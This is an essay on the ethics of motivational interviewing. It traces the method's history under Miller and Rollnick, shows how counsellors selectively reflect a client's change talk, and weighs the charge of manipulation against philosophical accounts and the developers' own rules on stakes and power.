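# The ethics of directive persuasion in motivational interviewing

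## What is motivational interviewing, and how does it steer people?

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a way of talking with people about change that strengthens their own motivation and commitment. The American psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 as a method for counselling problem drinkers, and has since developed it with Stephen Rollnick of Cardiff University. Nurses, dentists, teachers, probation officers and sports coaches now use it too. *The Mind and Heart When Helping* (Miller and Rollnick, 2023), the opening chapter of their textbook's fourth edition, reports that people teach or practice MI in at least 75 languages and that more than 2,000 controlled trials have involved it.

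The typical client half wants to change. A counsellor who uses motivational interviewing tries to get the client to argue for the change, and avoids arguing for it directly. The counsellor usually has a particular outcome in mind and chooses questions and responses that favor it, which is why critics have called the method manipulative.

### Where it came from

Miller trained in the 1970s in a strongly behavioral program at the University of Oregon, where a required course also taught Carl Rogers's client-centered counselling. Rogers held that people change when a counsellor offers them empathy, acceptance and genuineness. Miller later ran a trial of behavior therapy for problem drinkers in New Mexico, in which three supervisors ranked the nine counsellors for empathy. Miller and Rose report in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* that the ranking correlated at 0.82 with clients'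 drinking six months later, or about two thirds of the variance. The behavioral techniques being compared produced nearly the same results. Nine counsellors is a tiny sample, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the finding turned Miller's attention to how counsellors talk.

The method took shape in 1982 at a clinic near Bergen. Miller (2023), in *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, recalls role-playing difficult cases with Norwegian therapists who kept interrupting to ask why Miller had asked a particular question or repeated a particular remark. Their questions brought out rules that Miller had been following without noticing. Miller wrote up these rules in the 1983 paper, which the journal's editor wanted even though Miller protested that there were no data.

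The paper did link the rules to existing psychology, including Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance and Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. Festinger's theory holds that people feel discomfort when their words and beliefs conflict, and shift one to fit the other. Bem's holds that people attribute attitudes to themselves partly by listening to what they say. Both suggest letting the client voice the case for change. Rogers's work supplied the idea of a safe, accepting atmosphere in which a client might do that. But Miller worked out these connections afterwards. *Meeting in the middle* (Miller and Rollnick, 2012) describes MI as a "bottom-up" model that grew out of clinical practice without an underlying theory.

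Rollnick had been teaching the method in Britain when he and Miller met in Sydney in 1989. They published their first book, on addictive behavior, in 1991, and Rollnick then took the approach into general health care. They chose not to trademark, license or police the method, which helped it spread but also means anyone can call a conversation motivational interviewing.

### Two kinds of talk

Ambivalence is wanting to change and not wanting to change at the same time. In *Conversations about Change*, Miller and Rollnick (2013) regard it as the most common place to get stuck. Most smokers already know that smoking harms them, so another lecture adds little. Worse, an ambivalent person tends to respond to a helper's arguments for change by arguing against it. Miller and Rollnick call the helper's urge to correct people the "righting reflex".

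An ambivalent client speaks both for and against change, often in the same sentence. Change talk is anything the client says in favor of the change under discussion, and sustain talk is anything in favor of staying as they are. Miller credits the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein with sorting change talk more finely. Preparatory change talk expresses desire ("I'd like to cut down"), ability ("I could"), reasons ("I'd sleep better") or need ("I have to"). Change talk that is closer to action expresses commitment ("I will"), activation ("I'm ready to") or steps already taken ("I poured it down the sink"). Sustain talk comes in the same varieties.

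Whether a statement counts as change talk or sustain talk depends on the target behavior, the change the counsellor steers toward. "I'd miss her" is sustain talk if the target is to leave a marriage and change talk if the target is to save it. Someone therefore has to choose a target before the counsellor can steer.

Miller and Rollnick's workshop exercise illustrates the method. One person thinks of a change they have been putting off. A friend asks why they would want to make it, how they might succeed, what the three best reasons are, and how important it is and why. The friend then sums up the answers and asks, "So what do you think you'll do?" The friend never asks for a reason to stay the same. According to Miller and Rollnick, people usually come away feeling understood and hopeful, whereas only about one in 20 find it helpful when the friend lectures them instead. These are trainers'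 impressions from workshops, not trial results.

### What the counsellor does

Since 2013 the developers have divided the work into four processes, which overlap in practice:

- **Engaging** is building a trusting working relationship.
- **Focusing** is settling on a direction, and usually on a target behavior.
- **Evoking** is drawing out change talk and selectively reinforcing it.
- **Planning** is working out how the client will make the change, once the client is willing.

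Evoking sets MI apart from other counselling, but some steering happens earlier. The US government's guide for addiction counsellors, SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), notes that the client, the counsellor and the clinical setting all influence the focus. At an addiction clinic, for example, clients can expect alcohol or drugs to be on the agenda before anyone speaks.

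In all four processes, counsellors use the same core skills: open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. An open question invites more than a yes or no. An affirmation names a strength or an effort. A reflection is a statement of what the client said, or of what the counsellor thinks the client meant. SAMHSA recommends at least two reflections for every open question. A summary brings together several of the client's remarks. Any good listener does these things, but an MI counsellor also has a rule for choosing what to ask about, affirm, reflect and summarise.

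Nadia, an invented client, is a bookkeeper who drinks most of a bottle of wine every evening. Her doctor has sent her to a counsellor after a worrying blood test. The counsellor first asks what she thinks about being sent. She answers that it was the doctor's idea and that she isn't an alcoholic. "You're here because somebody else was worried," the counsellor says, and doesn't mention the word "alcoholic". Nadia relaxes a little. "I do sleep badly when I drink," she says, "but my evening wine is the only time I have to myself."

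The counsellor chooses to reply, "You sleep badly when you drink," and waits. Nadia says she is tired all the time, and that last week she snapped at her son over nothing. The counsellor remarks that she cares a lot about how she treats him, which is an affirmation, and asks how she would like their evenings to be. Nadia says she'd like to be awake for them, and that she could probably keep the wine for weekends, since she managed it for a month last spring. The counsellor sums up that she is tired, wants to be there for her son in the evenings, and has cut down before, then asks what she thinks she'll do.

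Everything in that summary came from Nadia, but the summary leaves out her hour to herself. This is an ordinary technique. In their *Glossary of Motivational Interviewing Terms* (2012), Miller and Rollnick call a summary that collects a client's change talk a "bouquet". SAMHSA points out that the client hears each piece of change talk up to three times: when she says it, when the counsellor reflects it and when the counsellor repeats it in the summary.

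The conversation turned on one reflection, and the counsellor could have answered the same sentence differently.

| Direction of the reflection | What the counsellor says | What Nadia will probably talk about next |
|---|---|---|
| Toward change | "You sleep badly when you drink." | Tiredness, and what else the drinking costs her |
| Toward the status quo | "That hour with the wine is the one part of the day that's yours." | How crowded her days are, and why she needs the wine |
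| Evenly | "The wine costs you sleep, and it gives you an hour of your own. Which of those is more on your mind?" | Whichever she picks |

All three are accurate, and Nadia could not fairly complain that the counsellor had put words in her mouth. The counsellor steers her by choosing which half of her sentence to repeat, because that half becomes the next topic. One such choice matters little, but a session contains dozens, and in directional MI, where the practitioner aims at one particular outcome, most of them favour that outcome. These choices seem to affect what clients say. Miller and Rose describe a trial in which the same counsellors heard about twice as much change talk when they used MI as when they confronted clients.

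The direction is not always clear from a single remark. SAMHSA advises counsellors who reflect both sides of a client's ambivalence to join them with "and" and put the change talk second, so a reflection that sounds balanced can still favour change. A counsellor can also exaggerate the sustain talk, a technique called "amplified reflection". "So nothing else in your day could ever be yours" appears to support Nadia's drinking, but it is meant to prompt her to disagree. Even a friendly question about what she enjoys in drinking may begin what the developers call a "running head start", in which the counsellor asks about the good side in order to ask about the bad side next.

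### Directing, guiding and following

Miller and Rollnick describe a range of helping conversations, from directing to following. A directing helper tells people what to do, as a doctor does when explaining how to take a medicine. A following helper listens and lets the other person lead, as one might with someone who is dying. They place MI between the two, in a guiding style. They compare this style to that of a hired guide in a foreign country, who knows the terrain but lets the traveller decide where to go.

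The comparison fits better when the client already has a goal, since a traveller has usually chosen the destination before hiring the guide. But Miller and Rollnick describe MI as arising from situations where the helper sees a beneficial change and the client seems reluctant or uninterested. They answer that the two should arrive at shared goals. Nadia, though, had not asked for help getting sober when the counsellor picked up the half of her sentence about sleep. Miller and Rollnick's own table of verbs lists "steer" under directing, while "motivate", "elicit" and "encourage" appear under guiding.

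The same leaning separates MI from Rogers. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) call Rogers's insights foundational but say that MI departs from client-centered counselling by "having intentional direction toward change". They write that reinforcing some kinds of client speech over others was "anathema" to Rogers, but note that in 1966 his student Charles Truax published findings suggesting that Rogers did this in his own sessions. If Truax was right, MI differs partly in being more candid about selecting what to reflect, which every counsellor has to do because they hear more than they can reflect. MI also has an explicit rule for selecting, aimed at a particular outcome, whereas Rogers's tradition offered little guidance beyond attending to feelings.

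### How the definition changed

The 1991 book did not define MI. Rollnick and Miller (1995), in *What is motivational interviewing?*, defined it as a "directive, client-centred counselling style for eliciting behaviour change" that helps clients explore and resolve ambivalence. The book's second edition (2002), quoted by Markland, Ryan and colleagues (2005), kept the word "directive". By 2009 the definition no longer included that word and described MI as a "collaborative, person-centered form of guiding". The technical definition in the 2012 glossary, published while the third edition was in preparation, uses "goal-oriented" and refers to "a specific goal". In the 2023 edition, Miller and Rollnick define MI as a kind of conversation about "change and growth" that is meant to make people more motivated and committed on their own account, and they do not mention direction or goals.

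This is partly because the developers now apply MI to questions such as what kind of life a person wants, where there may be no single behavior to aim at. "Directive" may also have become confusing once "directing" was the name of a style they warned against. The technique did not change, however. In 2023 Miller still wrote that MI "involves preferentially evoking and reinforcing client change talk", which describes Nadia's session as well as "directive" did.

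### The spirit of MI

Over the same years, Miller and Rollnick also developed their account of the attitude behind the technique. They were dismayed that early trainees seemed to be trying to trick clients into changing. "The words were there, but the music was wrong," Miller writes. In 1995 they named the missing element the spirit of MI, which now has four parts. Partnership treats the client as the expert on their own life. Acceptance means respecting people as they are without necessarily agreeing with them. Compassion, a later addition, is a commitment to put the client's welfare first. The fourth part was evocation, the assumption that clients already have motives and resources to draw out. The 2023 edition calls it empowerment and includes active support for the client's right to choose.

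It is not entirely clear how much of this spirit a practitioner needs. In 2009 Miller and Rollnick wrote that without the spirit "it is not MI". In 2023 they reassured beginners that embodying it is "not a prerequisite" for practicing, since few people could otherwise start. They say that a willingness and intention to be an accepting, compassionate and empowering partner is enough to begin with, and that the attitude comes with practicing the skills.

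## How did its developers answer the charge of manipulation?

Eleven years after first describing the method, Miller (1994) took up the charge in the third of a numbered series of articles titled *Motivational Interviewing*. He wrote it to get clinicians discussing the ethics of changing people's motivation.

The article starts with "denial", a popular word for clients' refusal to admit a problem. Miller thinks the word covers too many different things: lying, biased perception, unawareness, ambivalence, resistance, and reactance, which is the urge to push back against a threat to one's freedom. Nadia's "I'm not an alcoholic" could be any of them. The counsellor can tell her what a bottle of wine a night does to her liver if she has no idea. But if she knows and is torn, telling her again will do little, and the counsellor has to decide whether to work on her desire to stop.

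Miller then describes the "problem of motivation", which typically arises when a therapist thinks a client has a problem and enough reason to change, but the client disagrees. Even as a professional, the therapist can be wrong, which is easy to forget once they have called the client unmotivated.

A therapist in this position can do anything from waiting passively to coercing the client. Clients range from those who have no thought of changing to those who are ready to start. According to Miller, ethical worries arise when the therapist's strategy doesn't seem to match the client's readiness. It would be too passive for a doctor to keep quiet about Nadia's blood test because she hadn't asked, and too coercive to threaten to tell her employer. Miller's reference list includes Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state takes coercive treatment about as far as it can go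 by conditioning a violent teenager to feel sick at the thought of violence.

Much smaller mismatches may matter too. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial of MI for drug use in which the manual required therapists to end a single session with a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of the clients were ready, and as a group they stayed off drugs almost completely for the following year. Among the others, commitment to change fell back to zero just when the planning began, and they went on using drugs, though half as often. Paul Amrhein found this pattern in recordings after the trial had shown virtually no effect, so the explanation was plausible but still needed testing. It suggests, though, that a therapist can push clients further than they are ready to go without making anything like a threat.

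Miller presents MI as a middle way between passivity and coercion. The counsellor draws out the client's own motivation by making her notice a conflict between the problem behavior and something she values more. For Nadia, the conflict is between drinking wine and her evenings with her son.

But manipulation is also somewhere in the middle. The philosopher Joel Feinberg placed it between coercion and persuasion on a spectrum of force, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Being gentler than coercion therefore doesn't distinguish MI from manipulation. Marcia Baron, another philosopher discussed in the entry, treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and the opposite vice as failing to offer useful advice or letting a drunk friend drive home. This supports Miller's view that doing nothing can be wrong, but it doesn't establish which ways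 of stepping in are acceptable for a counsellor.

### Splitting the word

Miller next argues that people who call MI "manipulative" are both describing it and condemning it. Many words combine description with judgment in this way. The same shopper may be called "thrifty" in praise or "stingy" in criticism. A critic should therefore say what MI does to people and then explain why that is wrong.

This is a good procedure, and some philosophers have since recommended a similar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Anne Barnhill's argument that in applied ethics it often matters less to agree on a definition of manipulation than to find the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. Miller identifies three features of MI that might have prompted it: MI is effective at changing behavior, it does so in people who have not sought change,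 and it may work through processes that are not immediately apparent.

Changing behavior is not wrong in itself. A leaflet that persuades parents to vaccinate their children changes behavior, and it would be no more ethical if it failed. The psychologist David Buss uses "manipulation" roughly as a synonym for influence, and in that sense MI is manipulative whenever it works, as is teaching. Still, an effective counselling method needs more ethical scrutiny than one that never changes anyone.

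Acting on people who didn't ask for it is closer to what bothers critics. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. This fits Nadia, who was not inclined to cut down when she walked in. But it also fits someone who plans to ignore a lump in their neck until a friend talks them into seeing a doctor. Persuasion would be fairly pointless if people could use it only on those who already agreed.

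Consent may be missing, and MI clients differ a lot in how much they have given. Someone who books an appointment at a stop-smoking clinic has more or less asked for help. Rollnick's doctoral research was on brief MI with heavy drinkers in a hospital, some of whom may have come in about something else. A counsellor can fix much of this by asking, "Would it be all right if we talked about your drinking?" A yes gives permission to discuss the topic, but it's less clear that it covers every technique the counsellor will use.

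**Working through processes that are not apparent** is the hardest to defend. Nadia hears every word the counsellor says, but doesn't know that the counsellor is deliberately repeating her remarks about sleep and passing over those about the wine. Listening to herself, she may conclude that she mostly wants to cut down, even though the counsellor's choices have shaped what she said. By 2023 Miller could cite correlational, sequential and experimental studies in which counsellors' responses influenced the balance of change talk and sustain talk.

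A defender might reply that counsellors have to repeat something, so they can't avoid influencing clients. People defend "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, by pointing out that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Jones is on a packed subway train on the way to a job interview. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify a counsellor in choosing how to influence a client to get a particular result.

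A better defense is that the process, though unannounced, would still work if the counsellor explained it. The philosopher Alan Strudler holds that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. The session probably wouldn't have been spoiled if the counsellor had told Nadia, "I'll mostly ask about your reasons for cutting down, because going over the reasons for drinking tends to keep people stuck." People who try the developers' exercise at a workshop are there to learn the method, and the trainers report that they still leave feeling hopeful.

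Some of the techniques would do worse on this test. If Nadia knew that an amplified reflection was an exaggeration intended to make her disagree, she would have no reason to answer it as though the counsellor meant it. The running head start is less blatant, but Miller and Rollnick value its opening question, about the good side of drinking, partly for the "leverage and naturalness" it gives the next one, so a client who takes the opening question for simple curiosity has misunderstood it.

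### What philosophers count as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most of their accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers combine these accounts, and others doubt that any definition will work.

Influence that literally bypassed reason would resemble subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message makes them buy a drink without any thought. MI doesn't do this, since the counsellor spends the hour asking the client to think aloud. The legal scholar Sunstein gives a broader definition in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*: influence is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. Nadia reflects a good deal, though mostly on one side of the question. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen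 Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. MI is a borderline case under this definition, because the technique is in published textbooks and the counsellor could quickly explain it, but a client would have to know that there was something to ask about.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets people to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason. Nadia's reasons are real and her own. But Noggle's early version of the account also included faulty attention, which means dwelling on one thing when another matters more to the choice. The counsellor's summary left out Nadia's hour to herself. Whether that was trickery depends on how much the hour should have counted, and on whose view of that matters. Some proponents of the account ask whether the influencer thinks the resulting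 state of mind is faulty, which would clear any counsellor who sincerely believes that the drinking is the bigger issue. Others ask whether it really is faulty, in which case a sincere but mistaken counsellor could still be manipulating her.

Pressure means making someone worse off for refusing, as in nagging, emotional blackmail or peer pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will plainly be upset otherwise. The developers designed MI to avoid such pressure. It can still come from outside the conversation, as when a court has sent the client. Perhaps a milder form can also come from inside it, since a client may not want to disappoint a counsellor who has just praised her as a caring mother.

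In writing about nudges, T. M. Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, developed a definition of manipulation that fits MI especially well. A manipulator intends to control someone's beliefs and actions, and uses underhand means that violate the person's autonomy by subverting their decision-making. A government that imposes a cooling-off period on purchases without caring whether people return the goods isn't manipulating anyone, because it isn't trying to produce a particular choice. A counsellor using directional MI is trying to produce one, so whether the counselling is manipulative depends on whether the method is underhand.

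The same information may give one client a reason to act and simply pull another along. Wilkinson's water bill in New Zealand shows how much water an average family uses. Some customers probably cut down just to be like everyone else, but Wilkinson saw the figure, suspected a leak, and fixed the pipes. "You sleep badly when you drink" could work on Nadia in either way. She might think about her sleep and conclude that it matters, or she might drift into agreement with whatever she has just heard herself say.

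The table sets these accounts against Miller's three descriptions.

| Account of manipulation | Does it condemn changing behavior? | Does it condemn doing so unasked? | Does it condemn processes that are not apparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Yes, if they replace the client's own thinking or if she couldn't easily notice them |
| Trickery | No | No | Only if they leave her with a false belief, a bad reason or a distorted sense of what matters |
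| Pressure | No | Only if it costs her something to refuse | No, since pressure is usually obvious |
| Wilkinson | No | Not by itself, but her agreement would remove the wrong | Yes, if the counsellor uses them to control her choice by underhand means |

Miller's division is therefore useful. None of these accounts implies that MI is wrong just because it is effective, and a counsellor can answer most of the complaint about unrequested change by asking first. The complaint about hidden processes is harder to answer because it concerns the part of the method its developers regard as distinctive.

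### The 1995 exchange

Two British clinicians replied in the same journal the next year. Withers (1995), in *Motivational Interviewing*, asked whether MI's ethical problems differed from those of other psychological treatments, and suggested distinguishing the goals of therapy from the means of reaching them. The question is fair, since a cognitive therapist also tries to change how clients think and may see a need for change that they do not. But MI stands out for its explicit rule about which of the client's words to favor.

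Seager (1995), in *Healing Psychology's Own Motivational Conflicts*, thought Miller had defended MI "persuasively" against the charge of manipulation, at least in the pejorative sense. Seager saw the dispute as the latest round in a long conflict between behaviorists and psychoanalysts, and suggested that both camps could use a motivational intervention of their own. This may partly explain why people were arguing, but a criticism isn't wrong just because it comes from a psychoanalyst.

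Miller (1995), in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*, answered both. Miller argued that it is difficult to judge a method ethically apart from the goals and contexts in which people use it. Miller also argued that the concerns applied to psychotherapy more generally, and that a clearer understanding of how MI works might help with them.

Miller was surely right about the need to understand how MI works. As Wilkinson's water bill example shows, people who agree about every word the counsellor said could still disagree about whether it was manipulation if they disagree about what effect the words had. The claim about goals is more doubtful. Withers's distinction allows people to consider the goals, as long as they don't let a good goal settle whether the means were acceptable. Wilkinson holds that the problem with manipulation is how it works, and that people can be manipulated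 in their own interests.

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is close to MI. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would be glad he did, though many would also think it would have been better to find another way. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something counts against it even if the benefits outweigh it. If Irving's act is wrong in this sense, then Nadia's better health could justify the steering without showing that it was harmless. Wilkinson accepts such trade-offs and gives the example of lines painted on a road that make drivers feel they are going faster than they are. The lines manipulate drivers only slightly, if at all, and they prevent crashes.

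Miller's reply also implicitly concedes that doing MI skillfully doesn't guarantee doing it ethically, since nobody can judge MI without knowing its goals and context. Isra Black and Lisa Forsberg reach a similar conclusion in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, where they argue that whether a use of MI is permissible depends on factors outside the method. Lisa Forsberg has since responded to theoretical and methodological criticisms of MI with Miller himself in *What’s wrong with motivational interviewing?* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, 2025), which leaves further ethical criticisms for another article.

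### "Patient autonomy is a fact"

The developers' later answers are shorter and more categorical. By 2009, Miller and Rollnick had met many trainees who hoped to learn a trick for getting people to do things in spite of themselves, something like post-hypnotic suggestion. They wrote the second item on their list of things that MI is not in response to these trainees. They insist that a counsellor elicits the client's own arguments and cannot manufacture motivation that isn't there. They add that the change must be in the client's interest, which rules out using MI to sell things. They also object to using "MI" as a verb, because one should do it "for" or "with" people and never "to" them.

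The article words this item in two ways. The heading denies that MI is a way of tricking people into doing "what they don't want to do", while the abstract denies that it is a way of tricking them into doing "what you want them to do". The first charge is easier to deny, because an ambivalent person already half wants to change, and a counsellor who tricked her into it would not be making her do something she simply didn't want. Nadia might raise the second charge.

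Miller and Rollnick's main argument is that nobody can take over another person's power to choose. They cite Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps and wrote that even there prisoners could choose how to be. Answering practitioners' questions in *Understanding Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rollnick), Miller later said that autonomy "is a fact", not something a practitioner can give. He sees no conflict between evoking change talk and respecting autonomy, because change talk expresses the client's own motives.

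This is sensible as advice to practitioners, because a counsellor who accepts that Nadia will decide about her drinking has less reason to bully her. The work of the philosopher Sarah Buss also supports the argument. She points out that manipulators typically rely on their targets to make their own choices, and doubts that manipulation deprives anyone of autonomy.

As a defense against the charge of manipulation, the claim that people keep their power to choose would excuse too much. A swindler's victim also decides for herself to hand over the money. And if prisoners in a concentration camp kept their power to choose, then keeping that power doesn't show that other people have treated someone well. Critics who say that manipulation infringes autonomy usually mean that it interferes with how people use their power to decide, as lying to them can. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's words, manipulation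 "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Buss would say that what's wrong with this interference has little to do with autonomy, but it would still be wrong.

One of the practitioners bluntly asked the developers whether they weren't often disguising advice as eliciting change talk. Miller again replied that autonomy is a fact, and added that people who walk into an addiction clinic can hardly be surprised by what its staff want. This is a decent answer for clients who chose to come to the clinic, but it works less well for a patient in a hospital bed. Even at the clinic, clients may know what the staff want without knowing how they will try to get it.

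Rollnick's answer to the same question began, "That tension is for real." Rollnick imagined a client addicted to heroin who lives by prostitution and loves her daughter. Rollnick would work hard to build trust, ask permission before giving advice, stress that the choice was hers, and listen to what she thought of it. The advice would not need to be disguised. This reply is more convincing because it admits the conflict and deals with part of it by being open. But the client still would not know that the counsellor, while listening, was choosing which of her words to repeat.

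## When did the developers say it should not be used?

Most of the developers' warnings concern people who use MI and stand to gain or lose by the client's decision. Many are in that position, though Rollnick had nothing to gain from what the client with the heroin addiction decided.

The 2002 second edition of the developers' textbook has a chapter on ethics with four guidelines and cases from their own work. In that chapter, they wrote that they would worry about anyone who practiced MI without feeling "ethical itches".

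Two of the guidelines cover ordinary disagreement. A counsellor who feels uneasy, or who thinks a client wants something that isn't good for them, should ask what the client is hoping for, be open about their own hopes, and renegotiate what they will work on together. In one case, a woman asked Rollnick for ways to control her gambling and rated the importance of stopping at 9. Rollnick asked why it was so high and learned that 9 was her husband's rating, because he had threatened to leave her, and that her own was 2. She had once managed a large store and was now bored and lonely as a housewife. They talked about that instead, and six months later the gambling problem was gone.

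Clients sometimes know better than the therapist what will help them. A newspaper cartoonist asked Miller for hypnosis to get rid of an intrusive image of a man's face. Miller taught him cognitive-behavioral methods instead, because the research favored them, but the problem got worse. It disappeared after a single session of hypnosis. One case proves little about hypnosis, but Miller took it as a lesson in listening to what clients want.

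### What counts as a stake

Disagreement with a client is more worrying when the counsellor stands to gain from changing the client's mind. To explain why, the developers distinguish compassion, opinion and investment. Compassion is selfless concern for the client's welfare. Opinion is a judgment about which choice would serve the client best. Investment means that the counsellor gains or loses depending on which choice the client makes. A counsellor can have any of these without the others.

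A military recruiter has an investment in whether people enlist, since the recruiter's performance rating depends partly on how many do. An intake worker at a for-profit treatment program also has an investment. An investment can also push a professional to do less. In one of the developers' examples, a patient in pain wants a series of expensive tests, and the doctor's employer pays bonuses to doctors who order few such tests.

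By these definitions, wanting a client to get well is not a stake. But the developers also count emotional investments, which can look very similar to that wish. A counsellor recovering from the same problem as the client may identify with the client too closely and push whatever worked in their own recovery. Other professionals measure their own worth by how their clients turn out. If Nadia goes on drinking, a compassionate counsellor will be sorry for her, but one whose pride depends on her recovery will also feel like a failure and may push her harder to avoid that. Most good counsellors probably feel a little of both compassion and pride, and I doubt many could say how much of each.

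### The rule on personal investment and power

Under the guideline on investment, "the greater your personal investment in a particular client outcome, the more inappropriate" it is to use MI. Using MI is "clearly inappropriate" when that investment "may be dissonant with what is in the client's best interests", so a possible conflict is enough.

A similar guideline covers power. The more coercive power a practitioner's role gives them over the person, "the more caution is warranted", and if they also have a personal investment in what the person does, MI is inappropriate.

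So the rule is a sliding scale with two prohibitions. The developers' summary chart covers seven combinations. When practitioner and client want different things, the developers advise care but don't rule MI out, even if the practitioner also has power or has a stake that fits the client's interests. They do rule it out if the stake conflicts with those interests, even if the practitioner has no power. The chart has no column for power combined with a stake that fits the client's interests, but one of the cases covers it.

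| Case | Who gains if the person agrees | Power over the person | The developers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A psychiatrist discusses medication with a man who has just learned that he has schizophrenia | The patient | None mentioned | Appropriate |
| After he has stopped taking it several times and ended up in crisis, a community nurse encourages him to keep taking it | The patient, and the nurse, who avoids night calls and paperwork | None to speak of | Appropriate |
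| He is now in a secure hospital unit, and a social worker has orders to get him to accept medication so that his bed comes free | The staff, and perhaps the patient | The staff decide when he leaves | Unethical |
| A researcher tries to recruit patients for a clinical trial | The researcher, and perhaps the patients | None mentioned | Unethical |
| A psychologist tries to persuade an injured woman that her accident also explains why she has no job, which would increase her claim for damages | Her attorney, and perhaps the woman | None mentioned | Rollnick refused to do it |
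| A detective interviews a suspect | The detective | Yes | Inappropriate |

The nurse's and the researcher's cases are similar, despite the different verdicts. Both gain if the patient agrees, and both could argue that agreeing is good for the patient. One of Miller's own trials was behind on recruitment, and someone on the team suggested trying MI. Miller ruled it out even though every group would have received an active treatment, because nobody could separate the team's wish to recruit patients from the judgment that they would benefit. The nurse has better evidence that agreeing would help her patient. He has had a crisis each time he stopped the medication, and a psychiatrist who didn't share her stake had recommended it before she was involved.

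This suggests a test that the developers don't state, which is whether a person with nothing to gain would steer the client the same way. The test would also explain their strictest remark about stakes. They say that when either of two choices would suit the client but only one benefits the interviewer, the interviewer must not use MI to steer the client toward that one, even though neither choice would harm the client. A counsellor with nothing to gain would have no reason to steer the client toward either.

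In 2002, then, a practitioner with a stake in a client's decision could still use MI unless that stake might be the reason for steering the client. One attorney wanted to learn MI because her clients kept going back and forth over legal decisions and running up large bills. The developers trained her because she had a stake in whether her clients decided but not in what they decided. They warned her not to use it on the other side's clients.

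The case of the injured woman extends the rule to other people's interests. Rollnick had no strong interest in the size of her damages, but her attorney did, and Rollnick treated that as a reason to refuse. A counsellor on a fixed salary can similarly serve an employer's interest while having little personal interest in the outcome.

Power makes a stake worse because it takes away the client's simplest protection, saying no and leaving. A man on parole can't walk out on his parole officer the way the executive can walk out of a jet showroom. The developers point out that power can be coercive even if nobody uses it, as long as both people know about it and want different things.

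Clients are also less likely to be candid with someone who has power over them. MI relies on clients saying what they think, including what they like about their present behavior. A parolee who admits that he misses getting high may be giving his officer grounds to send him back to prison, so he has good reason to talk about how much he wants to stay clean. The officer will then hear plenty of change talk without knowing how much of it is true.

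When the practitioner has both power and a substantial stake, the developers' objection holds whether or not the change would be good for the client. In the secure unit example, they call it irrelevant whether freeing the bed would also be in the patient's interests. The test of the disinterested counsellor is therefore not enough here. The patient might benefit from the medication and a neutral doctor might well recommend it, but the people asking him to take it want his bed and can keep him until he agrees.

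### How the warnings changed

By 2009 the developers, Miller and Rollnick, had turned part of this into a short list of uses of MI that would be unethical: selling a product, filling private treatment beds and getting people to consent to research. In 2002 an intake worker at a private clinic might have argued that she could proceed with care because her patient badly needed treatment, but the 2009 list has no sliding scale that would allow this.

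A conversation Miller had on a transcontinental flight helps explain why a flat ban on selling makes sense. The woman in the next seat sold private jets to executives, most of whom didn't really need one. She explained that the key was to convince them that owning a jet was in their best interests. When Miller mentioned parallels with his own work, she became eager to hear all about MI, and Miller, sensing "smoke alarms", retreated behind a laptop. Many salespeople believe in what they sell, so a rule that let people steer whenever they thought the result was good for the other person would exclude hardly any of them.

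In 2009 Miller and Rollnick required that the change be in the client's interest, "not the interests of another person, service, or organization", and they apply this even to clients whom a court has ordered into treatment. They can't mean this literally, because other people on the road also benefit when a drunk driver stops drinking, and that can hardly count against helping the driver stop. Presumably they mean that the client must benefit and that someone else's benefit must not be the reason for the steering. They did not repeat the warning about coercive power in that passage, although it was meant to protect clients under court orders.

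MI's developers added compassion to the MI spirit in the third edition of their textbook, in 2013. Miller later explained that they did so because people can use some of the techniques in self-serving ways. Black and Forsberg quote the edition as ruling out MI "in pursuit of self-interest", but they doubt that compassion is enough of a guide, because a well-meaning practitioner can be wrong about what is good for the client. The edition's tenth chapter covers what to do when the client's and practitioner's goals differ. *Training medical students in motivational interviewing using a blended learning approach* credits MI's developers with an ethical framework of nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy and justice, the usual four principles of medical ethics.

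The compassion requirement is broader than the rule about stakes because it applies even to practitioners with nothing to gain. It is also much harder to check. A manager can quickly find out whether an intake worker gets a bonus for each admission, but not whether she is compassionate.

MI's developers, Miller and Rollnick, gave their bluntest warning in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI*, after a member of the trainers' network sent them a diamond company's advertisement for someone trained in MI to help it motivate people to buy diamonds. They wrote that the company had misunderstood what MI was for, and that people must never use it with the intention of selling products or of "getting people to do something that benefits the provider". The statement is undated, but it calls compassion a cornerstone of the MI spirit, so they probably wrote it after they added compassion to their description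 of that spirit.

Read literally, this would forbid the nurse to use MI, because she gets an undisturbed night when her patient takes his medication. The phrase about intention may allow it. If she is thinking of her patient's health and her own sleep is a welcome extra, she isn't using MI *in order to* benefit herself. The rule then depends on her motives, whereas in 2002 it depended more on her circumstances.

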